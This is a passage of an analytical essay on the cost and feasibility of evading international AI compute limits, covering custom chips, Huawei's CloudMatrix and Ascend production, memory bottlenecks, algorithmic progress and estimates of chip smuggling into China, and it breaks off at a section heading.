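Wiener's custom machine found DES keys for about 1/700 of what it would cost with leased desktop computers. Custom chips cannot gain nearly as much in AI, because training a model consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers called matrices, and Nvidia's chips already contain circuits for that. Epoch AI notes that H100s reach 70 to 75% of their peak performance when they only multiply matrices, so a new design has much less waste to remove.

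Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs) are the best test, because Google has designed them for AI over seven generations and now sells the latest, TPUv7 or Ironwood, to other companies. Google trained its Gemini 3 model entirely on TPUs. The analysis firm SemiAnalysis estimates, according to The Decoder, that owning a TPUv7 costs Google about 44% less than owning a comparable GB200 chip. Outside customers, who pay Google a markup, might save 30 to 50% per unit of effective compute.

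SemiAnalysis has since measured the difference on a running model. At buyers' prices, Ironwood produced 50.4% more tokens per dollar than Nvidia's B200 and 96% more than the B300, according to SemiAnalysis' *Internal vs external TCO*. This made its tokens 34% cheaper than the B200's and 49% cheaper than the B300's, close to what the firm had predicted. The gap narrows when the system must answer each user faster. At 100 tokens a second per user, SemiAnalysis' *AI inference glossary* gives $0.181 per million tokens for Ironwood and $0.222 for the B200, a saving of 18%.

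These tests measured inference, and the advantage in training could be larger or smaller. But a gain of 1.2 to 2 times is tiny compared with 700 times, and much of it comes from price. In most of its tests, SemiAnalysis found that TPUs were no faster than Nvidia's chips but cost less per hour.

The lower price partly reflects a smaller profit margin. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* calculates that if the seller's margin on custom chips were around 50%, the same capital would buy nearly 19% more racks. The factory that makes the chips receives only 2.5 to 3% of the cost of a GB200 data centre, so a state that manufactures its own chips could pay much less than the market price if its factories worked as well as TSMC's. Buyers can also bargain for lower prices. SemiAnalysis estimates that OpenAI saved about 30% on its Nvidia chips before installing any TPUs, because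 it could have bought TPUs instead.

Small buyers cannot expect even these gains, because designing a chip costs the same however many the designer orders. Suppose, for illustration, that a modern training chip and its software cost $500 million to develop, and that each finished chip saves 30% of the $54,000 that a GB200 chip costs with its share of the rack and network. The designer would save about $16,000 per chip and recover the development cost after about 31,000 chips, a cluster that would cost $1.7 billion at the GB200 price. An evader who needed 144 chips would pay about $3.5 million per chip for the design alone.

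An analyst can reasonably assume that a small evader uses commercial chips and that a large state designing its own chips saves perhaps half the cost.

### Many weaker chips: CloudMatrix 384

A country that can't buy or make the best chips can connect a larger number of weaker ones. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 links 384 of its Ascend 910C chips, each about a third as fast as Nvidia's Blackwell. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) describes 12 racks of processors around 4 racks of switches, which connect every chip to every other. Copper cables can't carry the signals across that many racks, so the system needs 6,912 optical transceivers. Nvidia announced a similar optical design for 256 H100s in 2022 but dropped it because it was too expensive, used too much power and was too unreliable.

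CloudMatrix has a peak of 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, 1.7 times that of a GB200 rack, and 3.6 times the memory, but it uses more power per operation. Tom's Hardware gives a total draw of 559 kilowatts and a power per operation 2.3 times the GB200's. Patel and colleagues' article now gives a total draw of about 600 kilowatts, 4.1 times that of a GB200 rack, and a power per operation 2.5 times as high.

ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* prices a CloudMatrix at about $8 million. The table shows what it would take to match the peak speed of the 100-rack cluster with each type of machine, using Patel and Nishball's prices for the Nvidia machines. The table leaves out buildings and the network between machines.

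| Machine | Number | Chips | Price | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GB200 NVL72 rack | 100 | 7,200 | $310 million | 14.5 MW |
| H100 server with eight chips | 2,275 | 18,200 | $432 million | 23 MW |
| CloudMatrix 384 | 60 | 23,040 | $480 million | 36 MW |

Huawei's hardware costs 55% more than the GB200 racks for the same peak speed, but only 11% more than the H100s. China builds and powers data centres more cheaply. ChinaTalk assumes construction costs $6 million per megawatt there and $10 million in the United States, and electricity costs 6 cents per kilowatt-hour against 9. With those prices and Epoch AI's annual charges, a year of CloudMatrix still costs about 1.5 times as much as a year of GB200s in America for the same peak speed. Electricity is only a tenth of CloudMatrix's yearly cost, so its higher power use adds little.

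Software widens the cost gap between Nvidia and Huawei machines. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) reports that Huawei engineers reached 30.0% utilisation when training a mixture-of-experts model on about 6,000 Ascend chips, up from 18.9% in their first set-up on 4,000. If an Nvidia GB200 cluster gets 40% and a Huawei CloudMatrix gets 30%, a useful operation costs about twice as much on the CloudMatrix. The comparison is rough, since the Beam team got below 40% on Nvidia chips.

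ChinaTalk's own comparison is more favourable to Huawei. It assumes that a chip can do 200 operations for each byte its memory delivers, and that nothing else slows it down. These assumptions imply 82% utilisation for CloudMatrix and 64% for the GB200, far above what anyone has measured in a large run. The article's figures also do not support its conclusion that a Chinese data centre filled with Nvidia H200s would come close to an American one in speed per dollar. The H200 site would cost about $16.6 billion over three years, compared with $10.4 billion for the American site, which would also be 9% faster.

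A factor of two in cost is unlikely to deter a state. One CloudMatrix, which costs $8 million, could complete a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 129 days at 30% utilisation. Larger projects are constrained by the number of chips, since matching 7,200 Nvidia chips takes 23,040 Huawei chips at peak speed and about 31,000 at these utilisation rates.

### Phones, laptops and gaming cards

If weak chips can substitute for strong ones, an adversary might try to use the billions that people already own. *Plan A*, a proposal by the AI Futures Project for an agreement between the United States and China, estimates that one frontier training run would need about 5 to 10% of the world's phones and computers, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. The Astral Codex Ten post concludes that even the Chinese government could not organise this secretly.

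Memory and communication are the main obstacles to training a large model on phones. A phone cannot hold a large model, so thousands of devices would have to split each copy between them and exchange results over home internet connections. Astral Codex Ten puts the largest successful decentralised run so far at about 0.1% of frontier scale, and that run used dedicated AI chips in different places, not phones.

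The estimate is reassuring only for limits near the frontier. If a treaty banned runs a thousand times smaller than frontier runs, and the difficulty fell in proportion, an adversary would need 0.005 to 0.01% of the world's devices. With eight billion devices in use, that is 400,000 to 800,000, only five to ten times as many as volunteers used to crack DES in 1997. An adversary would need fewer good gaming cards than phones.

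In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) take the threat from pooled gaming cards seriously, citing cryptocurrency mining as a precedent, but they expect whistleblowers or intelligence agencies to notice a large effort to pool them. They worry more about AI chips spread over many sites, such as 20 data centres with 5,000 H100s each. They argue that even if spreading the chips out raised the cost of a training run by 30%, a state that meant to break an agreement could easily afford it.

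*Plan A* also allows for growth in consumer computing power. Astral Codex Ten reports that this power would double in the mid-2030s at current rates, and that the plan would then have manufacturers redesign consumer chips so that they could not train AI, or have governments cap production of the chips.

### Price and power over time

A compute limit has to last, so the cost of hardware must be projected forward. Scher and Thiergart use the common estimate that the computing speed a dollar buys grows by a factor of 1.3 each year. The long-run rate in Epoch AI's table of chips is similar. Nvidia's V100 delivered 6.7 billion FLOP/s per dollar at its launch price in 2017, and the H100 delivered 22 billion in 2022, which works out to a factor of 1.27 each year.

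The same table gives 64 billion for the B200 of 2024, a much faster rise of 1.7 times a year. Launch prices exaggerate this rise, because the H100 has since become cheaper and an adversary can buy older chips. Epoch AI uses $44,000 for the H100, but by August 2025 an eight-chip H100 server cost $190,000, or under $24,000 per chip. At that month's prices for complete systems, GB200s gave 1.46 times as much peak speed per dollar as H100s.

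Energy efficiency has improved at a similar pace. By Epoch AI's figures, operations per joule grew by a factor of 5.4 between the V100 and the B200, or 27% a year. Some projections assume 40% a year.

Nvidia's next system, Vera Rubin, may bring a larger jump. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) reports that engineering samples running one model delivered 5 times the GB200's performance per dollar and 5.4 times its performance per megawatt. These are early results for inference, which benefits more than training does from faster memory and numbers stored in fewer bits, so they are a poor basis for forecasting training performance. The racks are also far more expensive. Foxconn, which assembles them, puts the price at about $9.1 million each and a one-gigawatt site at up to $47 billion, according to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at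 $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. Epoch AI's figure for the previous generation was $44 billion, so the price of a one-gigawatt site has barely changed while the computing power it supports has grown.

An adversary under export controls may get no benefit from the worldwide decline in computing costs. Demand has raised the price of Huawei's Ascend 950PR, the successor to the 910C, by about 20%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026). Dividing Huawei's expected revenue by its production target gives roughly $16,000 per chip, though the revenue includes other products and the company may miss the target.

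### What a national budget could buy

Cheaper chips explain only part of the growth in AI hardware. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* finds that the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or 3.3 times a year. If price-performance supplied 1.3 of that, owners must have spent about 2.5 times as much on the largest site each year. Budgets depend on politics and investors rather than engineering, so a forecast should treat them as a separate variable:

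compute available = budget × peak speed per dollar × utilisation × running time

*How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) uses this relation to estimate how large a training run the United States could carry out if it tried as hard as it could. The paper assumes that the government pools the private sector's chips and spends the same share of GDP as the Apollo programme did at its peak, which is 0.8%, or about $244 billion a year. The resulting estimate is a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027, about 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's.

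Berg and Ho estimate their headline figure in two ways. The first multiplies three years of the budget by the H100's price-performance at launch, which it assumes improves 1.3 times a year, and subtracts a fifth for costs other than hardware. A 100-day run on 8-bit numbers at 40% utilisation would then total 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. The second extrapolates Nvidia's sales and America's share of them to get 27 million H100e, which Berg and Ho equate with about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. However, the same run at 40% utilisation would total 1.9 × 10²⁹ FLOP on that hardware, which is close to their headline figure.

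The cost of the 100-rack cluster provides an independent check on the estimate. Three years' budget would buy 1,234 such clusters, including their buildings. In 100 days at 40% utilisation, they would perform 7.7 × 10²⁸ operations on 16-bit numbers, or twice that on 8-bit numbers if utilisation stayed at 40%. So the estimate does not depend on the H100's launch price or on much further progress in chips.

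Berg and Ho's power estimate is weaker. They calculate that 27 million H100e would need 7.4 gigawatts, which the 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity newly planned for 2027 could cover. At the GB200's efficiency, the same hardware would draw about 22 gigawatts before cooling. The difference comes partly from their assumption that efficiency improves 40% a year. They also list 40% utilisation among the inputs for power, apparently treating a chip that runs at 40% of its peak speed as if it drew 40% of its maximum power. In Epoch AI's later cost model, equipment draws 71% of its maximum on average. Even if newer chips needed half as much power as the GB200 for the same computing capacity, the project would need 11 gigawatts at full load, and supplying that to one site by 2027 would be much harder than Berg and Ho suggest.

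Berg and Ho's assumption about spending now looks modest. Epoch AI reports that American investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking reached 1.4% of GDP in the first quarter of 2026, well above the Apollo share, without any national project. The government could still pool the country's compute, which Berg and Ho estimate would by itself make the largest project four to five times as big.

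They also say the run might come later, because a war over Taiwan could cut off the supply of chips and because developers need time for trial runs at intermediate sizes, which more money does little to shorten. For a country that cannot buy freely from Nvidia, the formula gives an upper bound at best, because the country can buy only as many chips as are for sale to it.

### Needing less compute for the same model

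Developers also keep finding ways to train an equally capable model with fewer operations, through better model designs, training methods and data. This algorithmic progress weakens a fixed compute limit even if no one builds another chip. Scher and Thiergart use an estimate that the number of operations needed falls by a factor of about 3 each year, taken from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues. In Scher and Thiergart's example, a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would take about 1,000 in 2024.

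Other estimates put the rate at about 6 times a year, or at 16 to 60 times. The estimates differ largely because they measure different things. The threefold rate is based on how well models predict text, which researchers can track over many years. Scores on tests of skill, which reflect more of what developers improve, suggest the sixfold rate. The highest estimates measure how much less compute a later developer needs to match a result others have already achieved. A later developer knows that the result is possible and can train on data produced by stronger models, advantages the leading developer doesn't have.

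The table applies each rate to a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. The last column shows how low the limit would have to be after two years to stop the same models it stopped at the start.

| Fall in compute needed, per year | Halves in | Falls tenfold in | Equivalent limit after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 7.6 months | 25 months | 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP |
| 6 times | 4.6 months | 15 months | 2.8 × 10²² FLOP |
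| 16 times | 3 months | 10 months | 3.9 × 10²¹ FLOP |
| 60 times | 2 months | 7 months | 2.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP |

The catch-up rate is the relevant one for a limit meant to keep a known dangerous capability out of reach, because an evader is following someone who has already achieved it. But a rate of 60 times a year seems unlikely to last long. Three years of it would cut the compute needed by a factor of 216,000, and a follower soon runs out of other people's improvements to copy. A treaty that halted frontier training would also cut off the supply of stronger models to learn from, and might slow research. Scher and Thiergart warn, however, that AI systems may learn early to do the intellectual work of finding better algorithms, which would speed up that work.

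Cheaper hardware weakens a compute limit by letting more people afford to break it, although the set of forbidden models stays the same. For an evader, the savings from cheaper hardware and better algorithms multiply. A model that needs 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $7 million to train at the price in the worked example. If algorithms improve threefold a year and hardware price-performance improves 1.3-fold, an equally capable model would cost about $460,000 two years later. If algorithms improve 16-fold a year instead, it would cost about $16,000.

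## How many AI chips a country can make under supply limits

A country that cannot buy AI chips freely has to make them, and its factories then limit its compute more than its budget does. China is the main case. Huawei designs its leading AI chips, the Ascend series. The foundry SMIC makes their logic dies, and the memory company CXMT is starting to make high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for them. American and allied export controls keep the best manufacturing equipment from SMIC and CXMT. Nearly all the forecasts below come from American research firms and institutes, which have to infer Chinese output from equipment purchases, company filings, dismantled chips and leaks.

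### From wafers to finished chips

A foundry prints many copies of a die on each wafer, and defects ruin some of them. Another factory mounts the good dies in a package with the memory, and some of the packages fail too. If there is enough memory, the calculation is:

good dies = wafers × dies per wafer × die yield

compute = (good dies ÷ dies per package) × packaging yield × H100e per chip

Larger dies yield fewer working chips per wafer because fewer fit on it and each is more likely to contain a defect. If defects fall at random, yield drops exponentially with area. In an example from Epoch AI's 2026 study of Huawei, a 137 mm² phone chip has a yield of 70%, while an 800 mm² die with the same defect density would have a yield of 12%.

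The table applies that defect density, about 0.26 per square centimetre, to Huawei's Ascend 910C and its successor, the 950. It uses die sizes and packaging yield from Epoch AI, and standard 300-millimetre wafers.

| | Ascend 910C | Ascend 950 |
|---|---|---|
| Logic dies per package | 2 of about 665 mm² | 2 of about 400 mm² |
| Dies per wafer | 80 | 143 |
| Die yield | 18% | 35% |
| Good dies per wafer | 14 | 50 |
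| Finished chips per wafer, at 80% packaging yield | 5.7 | 20 |
| H100e per chip | 0.79 | 0.51 |
| H100e per wafer | 4.5 | 10 |

The 950 is the weaker chip, but a wafer of 950s gives more than twice as much compute. SMIC's real yields are secret and the two chips use different manufacturing processes, so the size of this advantage is uncertain.

The calculation helps settle a disagreement about the 950's drop in performance. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire takes the drop as a possible sign that Huawei is struggling to make advanced chips in China. Epoch AI thinks Huawei probably shrank the dies to get more of them. Both can be right, because poor yields make smaller dies worthwhile.

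Ignoring timing can distort a forecast as badly as using the wrong yield. Wang, Xie and Patel (2026), in *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, expect CXMT to raise its HBM capacity from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to about 30,000 at the end of 2026. Epoch AI allows five months between the start of a memory wafer and the finished AI chip. With that delay and steady growth, about 110,000 wafers go into chips finished in 2026. Multiplying the end-of-2026 capacity by 12 gives 360,000, more than three times as many, because it ignores both the delay and the growth during the year.

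### The scarcest input

Each 910C needs two logic dies and eight stacks of HBM. A factory that runs out of either has to stop, however much it has of the other:

finished chips = packaging yield × the smaller of (good dies ÷ 2) and (HBM stacks ÷ 8)

Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, estimate that China obtained 13 million foreign HBM stacks, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs. This divides the total by the eight stacks in each chip and assumes that no chips fail in packaging. At the 80% packaging yield Epoch AI uses, the same stacks would make 1.3 million chips.

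When memory is the scarcest input, doubling the supply of logic dies adds no finished chips. An estimate based on wafers alone is therefore only an upper bound, and it can be far too high.

The rule holds for a fixed design, but designers can change a chip so that it needs less of a scarce part. Huawei sells the 950 in two versions. The 950DT, in its smaller configuration, needs four HBM stacks instead of eight. According to Epoch AI, the 950PR probably replaces HBM with a slower, more plentiful memory similar to LPDDR, the type found in phones. An analyst who assumed that every chip Huawei makes in 2026 needs the same parts as the 910C would miss about half of that production.

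### The stock of foreign dies and memory

Much of Huawei's output so far has depended on parts from abroad. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues estimate that Huawei got more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC, in violation of export controls, while SMIC was still building up production. They estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 chips in 2024, mostly the older 910B, and 805,000 in 2025, including 653,000 910Cs.

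A 910B contains one of these dies and a 910C contains two. The two years' shipments would therefore have needed about 2 million good dies, or 2.5 million to allow for 20% being lost in packaging. The TSMC stock could have supplied all of them. McGuire also raises the possibility that few or none of the 910Bs and 910Cs contained SMIC dies.

Patel, Kourabi and colleagues expected the stock to run out by the middle of 2026, but they thought SMIC could take over. They put its capacity for advanced chips (7-nanometre class and better) at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. They wrote that 20,000 wafers a month would be enough for "millions of Ascend die per month". This must mean millions a year, because 20,000 wafers hold only 1.6 million dies of the 910C's size, even with no defects. At 14 good dies per wafer, 20,000 wafers a month would yield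 3.4 million dies a year, enough for 1.7 million 910Cs before packaging losses, so the conclusion that SMIC could replace TSMC still holds.

Memory was harder to replace. Samsung supplied 11.4 million of the 13 million foreign stacks, including 7 million in the month after the United States announced controls on HBM in December 2024, before they took full effect. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues expected CXMT to make only about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. They calculated that Huawei could have made more than 5 million of these chips with unlimited memory.

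China's negotiating position supports this view of the bottleneck. In trade talks, Chinese officials asked Washington to relax its controls on HBM but did not ask for more access to TSMC or lithography machines.

### Why an American official said 200,000

In June 2025, a US Commerce Department official said Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. McGuire reports the figure as the department's estimate for China as a whole, and adds that people familiar with Huawei's plans expected 300,000 to 400,000. In September 2025, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues published their figure of 805,000 and called the 200,000 estimate "significantly off the mark".

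Part of the gap may come from whose dies each estimate includes. The 805,000 figure covers every Ascend chip that Huawei shipped, including those with dies that TSMC had made earlier. An official asked how many chips Huawei could make might reasonably have counted only what Chinese factories could produce.

Estimates also mix up dies and finished chips. McGuire cites a SemiAnalysis estimate of up to 1.5 million dies for 2025, but each 910C chip contains two dies, and many of the dies were waiting for memory. Counting each die as a finished chip would make the estimate several times too high.

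The sources also differ on the year. McGuire says SemiAnalysis forecast 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips for 2025. In their September article, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues at SemiAnalysis forecast a similar range for 2026, after the foreign memory has run out.

Even so, 200,000 chips is not a good estimate of what Huawei could deliver in 2025. Epoch AI later put that year's production at 800,000. Its agreement with SemiAnalysis is not fully independent evidence, since it takes some of its inputs from SemiAnalysis, but a teardown also found TSMC dies and Korean memory in a 910C. An estimate of what a rival can field this year should include stocks of such foreign parts, while an estimate of what it could keep making under tight controls should leave them out.

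### Huawei's output compared with Nvidia's

Epoch AI bases its 2026 forecast on where the chips' memory comes from. The table gives Epoch's chip counts and the compute of each group, calculated using Epoch's conversion rates.

| Chip | Source of memory | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| 910C | Stockpiled foreign HBM, stretched by smuggling in 2025 | 430,000 | 340,000 |
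| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | 880,000 |

Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million chips in the same year, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Huawei's output would therefore be just under 4% of Nvidia's, or 6% at the ends of the confidence intervals that most favor Huawei.

Epoch AI also estimates that Huawei's output could stay near 1% of Nvidia's through 2028 if it used only Chinese HBM. This projection leaves out the 950PR, which uses slower memory. If that memory is Chinese too, Huawei's chips with domestic memory of either kind would total about 500,000 H100e in 2026, or 2.2% of Nvidia's output. That is the better estimate of what Huawei could have made in 2026 without foreign memory, but it may not hold for later years because Huawei's published plans through 2029 show no further use of the slower memory.

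The reasons for Huawei's compute deficit change over time. In 2026, by Epoch AI's estimate, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as China's factories can supply to Huawei and gets 2.7 times as much compute from each gigabyte, which together make a gap in total compute of about 200 times. By 2028 the memory advantage shrinks to 11 times, but Nvidia gets 9 times as much compute from each gigabyte, so the gap is still about 100 times.

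Compared with this study, the 2025 forecast by Patel, Kourabi and colleagues was about right on domestic HBM but too low on total production. They estimated that domestic HBM would be enough for 250,000 to 300,000 chips, close to Epoch AI's 240,000. But they predicted that Huawei would make fewer than a million Ascends in 2026 without more foreign HBM. Epoch AI estimates 1.5 million, which matches the shipments Huawei expected, according to the *Wall Street Journal*. Most of the difference comes from the 950PR, which uses slower memory. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues had considered such memory but dismissed it as unsuitable for leading language models and large-scale inference.

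McGuire assumes a number of chips and multiplies it by the performance in Huawei's published plans, rather than working through the production chain. In his median case, Huawei makes 1 million chips in 2026 and 2 million in 2027, which amounts to under 3% of Nvidia's compute in the first year and 1% in the second. His aggressive case doubles the number of chips, which raises the shares to 4% and 2%. He described the aggressive figure for 2025, 800,000 chips, as double the highest public estimates, although SemiAnalysis had already published 805,000. Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 million for 2026 is halfway between his two cases. His conclusion that Huawei would make only a small fraction of Nvidia's compute still holds, because he tested it against twice the output he expected.

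| Forecast | Result | Most sensitive to |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues, for 2026 | 250,000–300,000 910Cs from Chinese HBM | CXMT's output of stacks; another million would add at most 125,000 chips |
| McGuire, for 2026 | 1–2 million chips, under 3% to 4% of Nvidia's compute | The assumed number of chips; doubling it roughly doubles the share |
| Epoch AI, for 2026 | 1.5 million chips, under 4% of Nvidia's compute | The number of 950PRs; halving it would cut Huawei's compute by 22% |
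| Epoch AI, for 2028 | About 1 million H100e from Chinese HBM, 1% of Nvidia's | CXMT's HBM wafers and yield, and the performance of Nvidia's next chips |

Expressing production as a share of Nvidia's output helps in judging who is ahead, but a limit on training runs depends on the absolute amount of computing power. If Huawei's customers could pool the 880,000 H100e and use them at 30% utilisation, the chips would perform 10²⁴ operations in about an hour. Some developers may not reach 30%. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek could not complete a training run for its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, even with help from Huawei engineers, and went back to Nvidia.

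### New factories for logic dies

The first argument for much higher output is that Huawei is adding two dedicated plants, which could eventually exceed the current output of SMIC's comparable lines, according to Tom's Hardware. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues estimate that Huawei spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, up from almost nothing in 2022, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer.

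Tom's Hardware's *China to increase leading-edge chip output by 5x in two years* reports a national goal of 100,000 advanced wafers a month within one to two years. Estimates of the starting point differ. The newspaper Nikkei puts it below 20,000 wafers a month, while SemiAnalysis's model has SMIC approaching 50,000 in 2025. The bank UBS estimates 30,000 to 50,000 for a much broader group that includes older 22- and 28-nanometre processes, which favours the lower figure. Equipment is also a problem. SMIC's co-chief executive told investors that some machines the company had already bought might not go into use in 2026 because it lacked the supporting equipment.

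Some observers think logic dies are already the tighter constraint. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, argue that SMIC's limited capacity holds Chinese firms back more immediately than their design skills do. James (2026), in *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*, reports that SMIC used 93.7% of its capacity in the second quarter of 2026. That figure is weaker evidence because SMIC also makes many chips on older processes.

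By a rough calculation from the yields in the first table, Epoch AI's 1.07 million Ascend 950s would take about 4,400 wafers a month. If SMIC also had to make the dies for the 430,000 910Cs, the total would be about 10,700 a month. That is under a fifth of the 60,000 a month that Patel, Kourabi and colleagues forecast for 2026, but more than half of Nikkei's figure. The total excludes phone chips and any chips SMIC makes for Huawei's competitors.

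Whether dies or memory is scarcer depends partly on which capacity estimate is right and partly on the chip. While HBM is short, new die factories would do little to raise output of the 950DT, but they could help with the 950PR, which needs no HBM if Epoch AI is right about its memory.

### More memory, and different memory

CXMT has plenty of wafers but uses few of them for HBM. Wang and colleagues expect it to reach 350,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026, with 30,000 (about 9%) used for HBM. For the end of 2028, they forecast 500,000 wafers a month, with 100,000 used for HBM. CXMT has a commercial reason to limit how much HBM it makes, since ordinary memory currently earns higher margins.

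Beijing could order CXMT to switch faster if it cared more about AI chips than about the company's profits, and the forecast already assumes some official pressure. But CXMT would still need a reliable process and the equipment to make vertical connections through each memory die and stack the dies. Part of the shortage is therefore a choice that Beijing could reverse, though not within a few months.

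Reports from late 2026 suggest that CXMT's process for making high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is not yet reliable. Mujtaba, in *China's Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock*, reports that CXMT had delayed its HBM3 to the second half of the year. In October, Reuters reported in *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* that the company would begin limited production of the newer HBM3E within two months. Only 20 to 30% of its output was usable, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix, the market leader. If CXMT matched SK Hynix's yield, it would get 2.3 to 3.5 times as much HBM3E from the same wafers, so yield may matter as much as new factories over the next two years.

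In November, Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* said that no Chinese company could yet make HBM in volume. XMC, a smaller maker that Epoch AI counts as a second supplier, had been building an HBM line since early 2024 but had not confirmed any production.

These reports cast doubt on Epoch AI's estimate of 240,000 950DTs with Chinese HBM, because memory has to be in volume production months before the finished chips appear. Removing all 240,000 would lower Huawei's estimated output for the year to about 760,000 H100e, or 3.3% of Nvidia's.

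The type of memory in the 950PR matters more. Epoch AI infers that it is not HBM, partly because a purported photograph of the chip shows the memory modules too far from the logic dies. But Tom's Hardware's November survey describes a Huawei card with a 950PR and 112 gigabytes of HBM. Huawei designed this memory itself, and the manufacturer is not named. If it is true HBM and 750,000 chips carry it, they need 84 million gigabytes. Epoch AI estimates Huawei's supply of Chinese HBM for the year at only about 23 million gigabytes. Either the card's memory is not true HBM, or somebody is making several times more HBM for Huawei than analysts have counted.

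It is also uncertain whether Huawei will make 750,000 950PRs, since the number comes from a reported production target. A September press release from Huawei, Media OutReach Newswire's *Huawei designs computing system linking one million artificial intelligence processors* (2026), says the company is deploying and testing a cluster of 256,000 cards for its new Ascend 950 system. A complete cluster would use about a quarter of the 950s in Epoch AI's forecast, which suggests large-scale production, but the release does not give the number of cards in place. Meanwhile, Reuters reports that Huawei and three Chinese competitors have raised their AI chip prices by 20 to 50% as memory costs hampered their efforts to increase production.

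A 950PR is less useful for training than you would expect from its H100e figure, because its memory moves 1.6 terabytes a second, compared with 4 for the 950DT. Huawei designed the 950PR for the stage of inference in which a model reads its prompt, which needs a lot of arithmetic but less data movement.

Better chips would get more compute from the same memory. Reuters' *China's Huawei Sets 2027 Launch For New AI Chips* (2026) reports that Huawei plans to launch the two versions of the Ascend 960 in the first and third quarters of 2027. The 960 should be about twice as fast as the 950. McGuire had expected it in the last quarter of 2027. An earlier launch would raise Huawei's output that year only if the factories can make the chip in quantity.

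By 2030 the ceiling could be much higher. In Epoch AI's optimistic case, China starts 2 million wafers a month for ordinary and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and uses 30% of them for HBM. Huawei would then make 12 to 18 million H100e a year, only 12 to 18% of the compute Epoch AI expects from Nvidia in 2028. According to Tom's Hardware, the research firm Citrini projects only about 1.41 million memory wafers a month. With the same share used for HBM, Huawei would make 8 to 13 million H100e a year.

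Huawei would also need enough logic dies to go with that memory. If each wafer yielded 10 H100e, as with the 950, Epoch AI's optimistic case would require 100,000 to 150,000 advanced wafers a month, more than the 80,000 that Patel, Kourabi and colleagues expect from SMIC in 2027. Better yields and designs would lower the requirement, but if those improvements came slowly, logic dies would again become the scarcest input.

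## How many chips are imported and smuggled

Chinese developers also get chips from abroad. They have bought from Nvidia and AMD when both governments allowed it, and smugglers have brought in chips that the United States had banned. Analysts can get a good count of the legal purchases from company accounts, but they have to infer the amount of smuggling from the cases that prosecutors and journalists have found.

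Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the most detailed estimate of chip smuggling, finds that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The figure leaves out chips that Chinese firms rent in other countries. Epoch AI estimated smuggling twice, once from chips leaving the legal supply chain outside China (diversion) and once from sales inside China (resale). Nearly every smuggled chip goes through both steps, so the two totals should roughly agree.

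### From alleged diversions to a total

Epoch AI collected allegations from indictments and press investigations. The alleged quantities total about 282,000 H100e, and two cases account for nine tenths of that.

In the larger case, prosecutors allege that a co-founder of the American server maker Supermicro and two other people conspired to divert $2.5 billion worth of its servers, which Epoch AI converts to about 141,000 H100e. The co-founder has pleaded not guilty, and prosecutors have not charged the company, according to The Straits Times' *US Department of Justice sent Nvidia subpoenas*. In the other case, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI converts the missing 50,000 to 111,000 H100e. American authorities are investigating Megaspeed, which denies wrongdoing.

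A missing chip is not necessarily in China, and the Supermicro indictment explicitly says only that $510 million worth of servers got there. Epoch AI therefore discounts both cases. It assumes that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion of the Supermicro servers were diverted to China, and between none and all of Megaspeed's missing chips. It then allows for false or exaggerated reports, with a median accuracy of 80%, and divides by the share of smuggling that comes to light:

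smuggled compute = alleged diversions × share that reached China × accuracy of reports ÷ detection rate

Epoch AI ran this as a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer calculates the total many times, drawing a random value for each uncertain input each time. A single calculation with the midpoints gives nearly the same total. The table includes the ten smaller cases as reported.

| Case | Alleged H100e | Share assumed to have reached China | H100e after discount |
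|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro servers | 141,000 | 75% | 105,750 |
| Megaspeed | 111,000 | 50% | 55,500 |
| Ten smaller cases | 30,000 | 100% | 30,000 |
| Total | 282,000 | | 191,250 |

With 80% accuracy and a detection rate of 25%:

191,250 × 0.8 ÷ 0.25 = 612,000 H100e

Epoch AI's simulation gives a median of about 530,000 for this route, with a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

### How much depends on the detection rate

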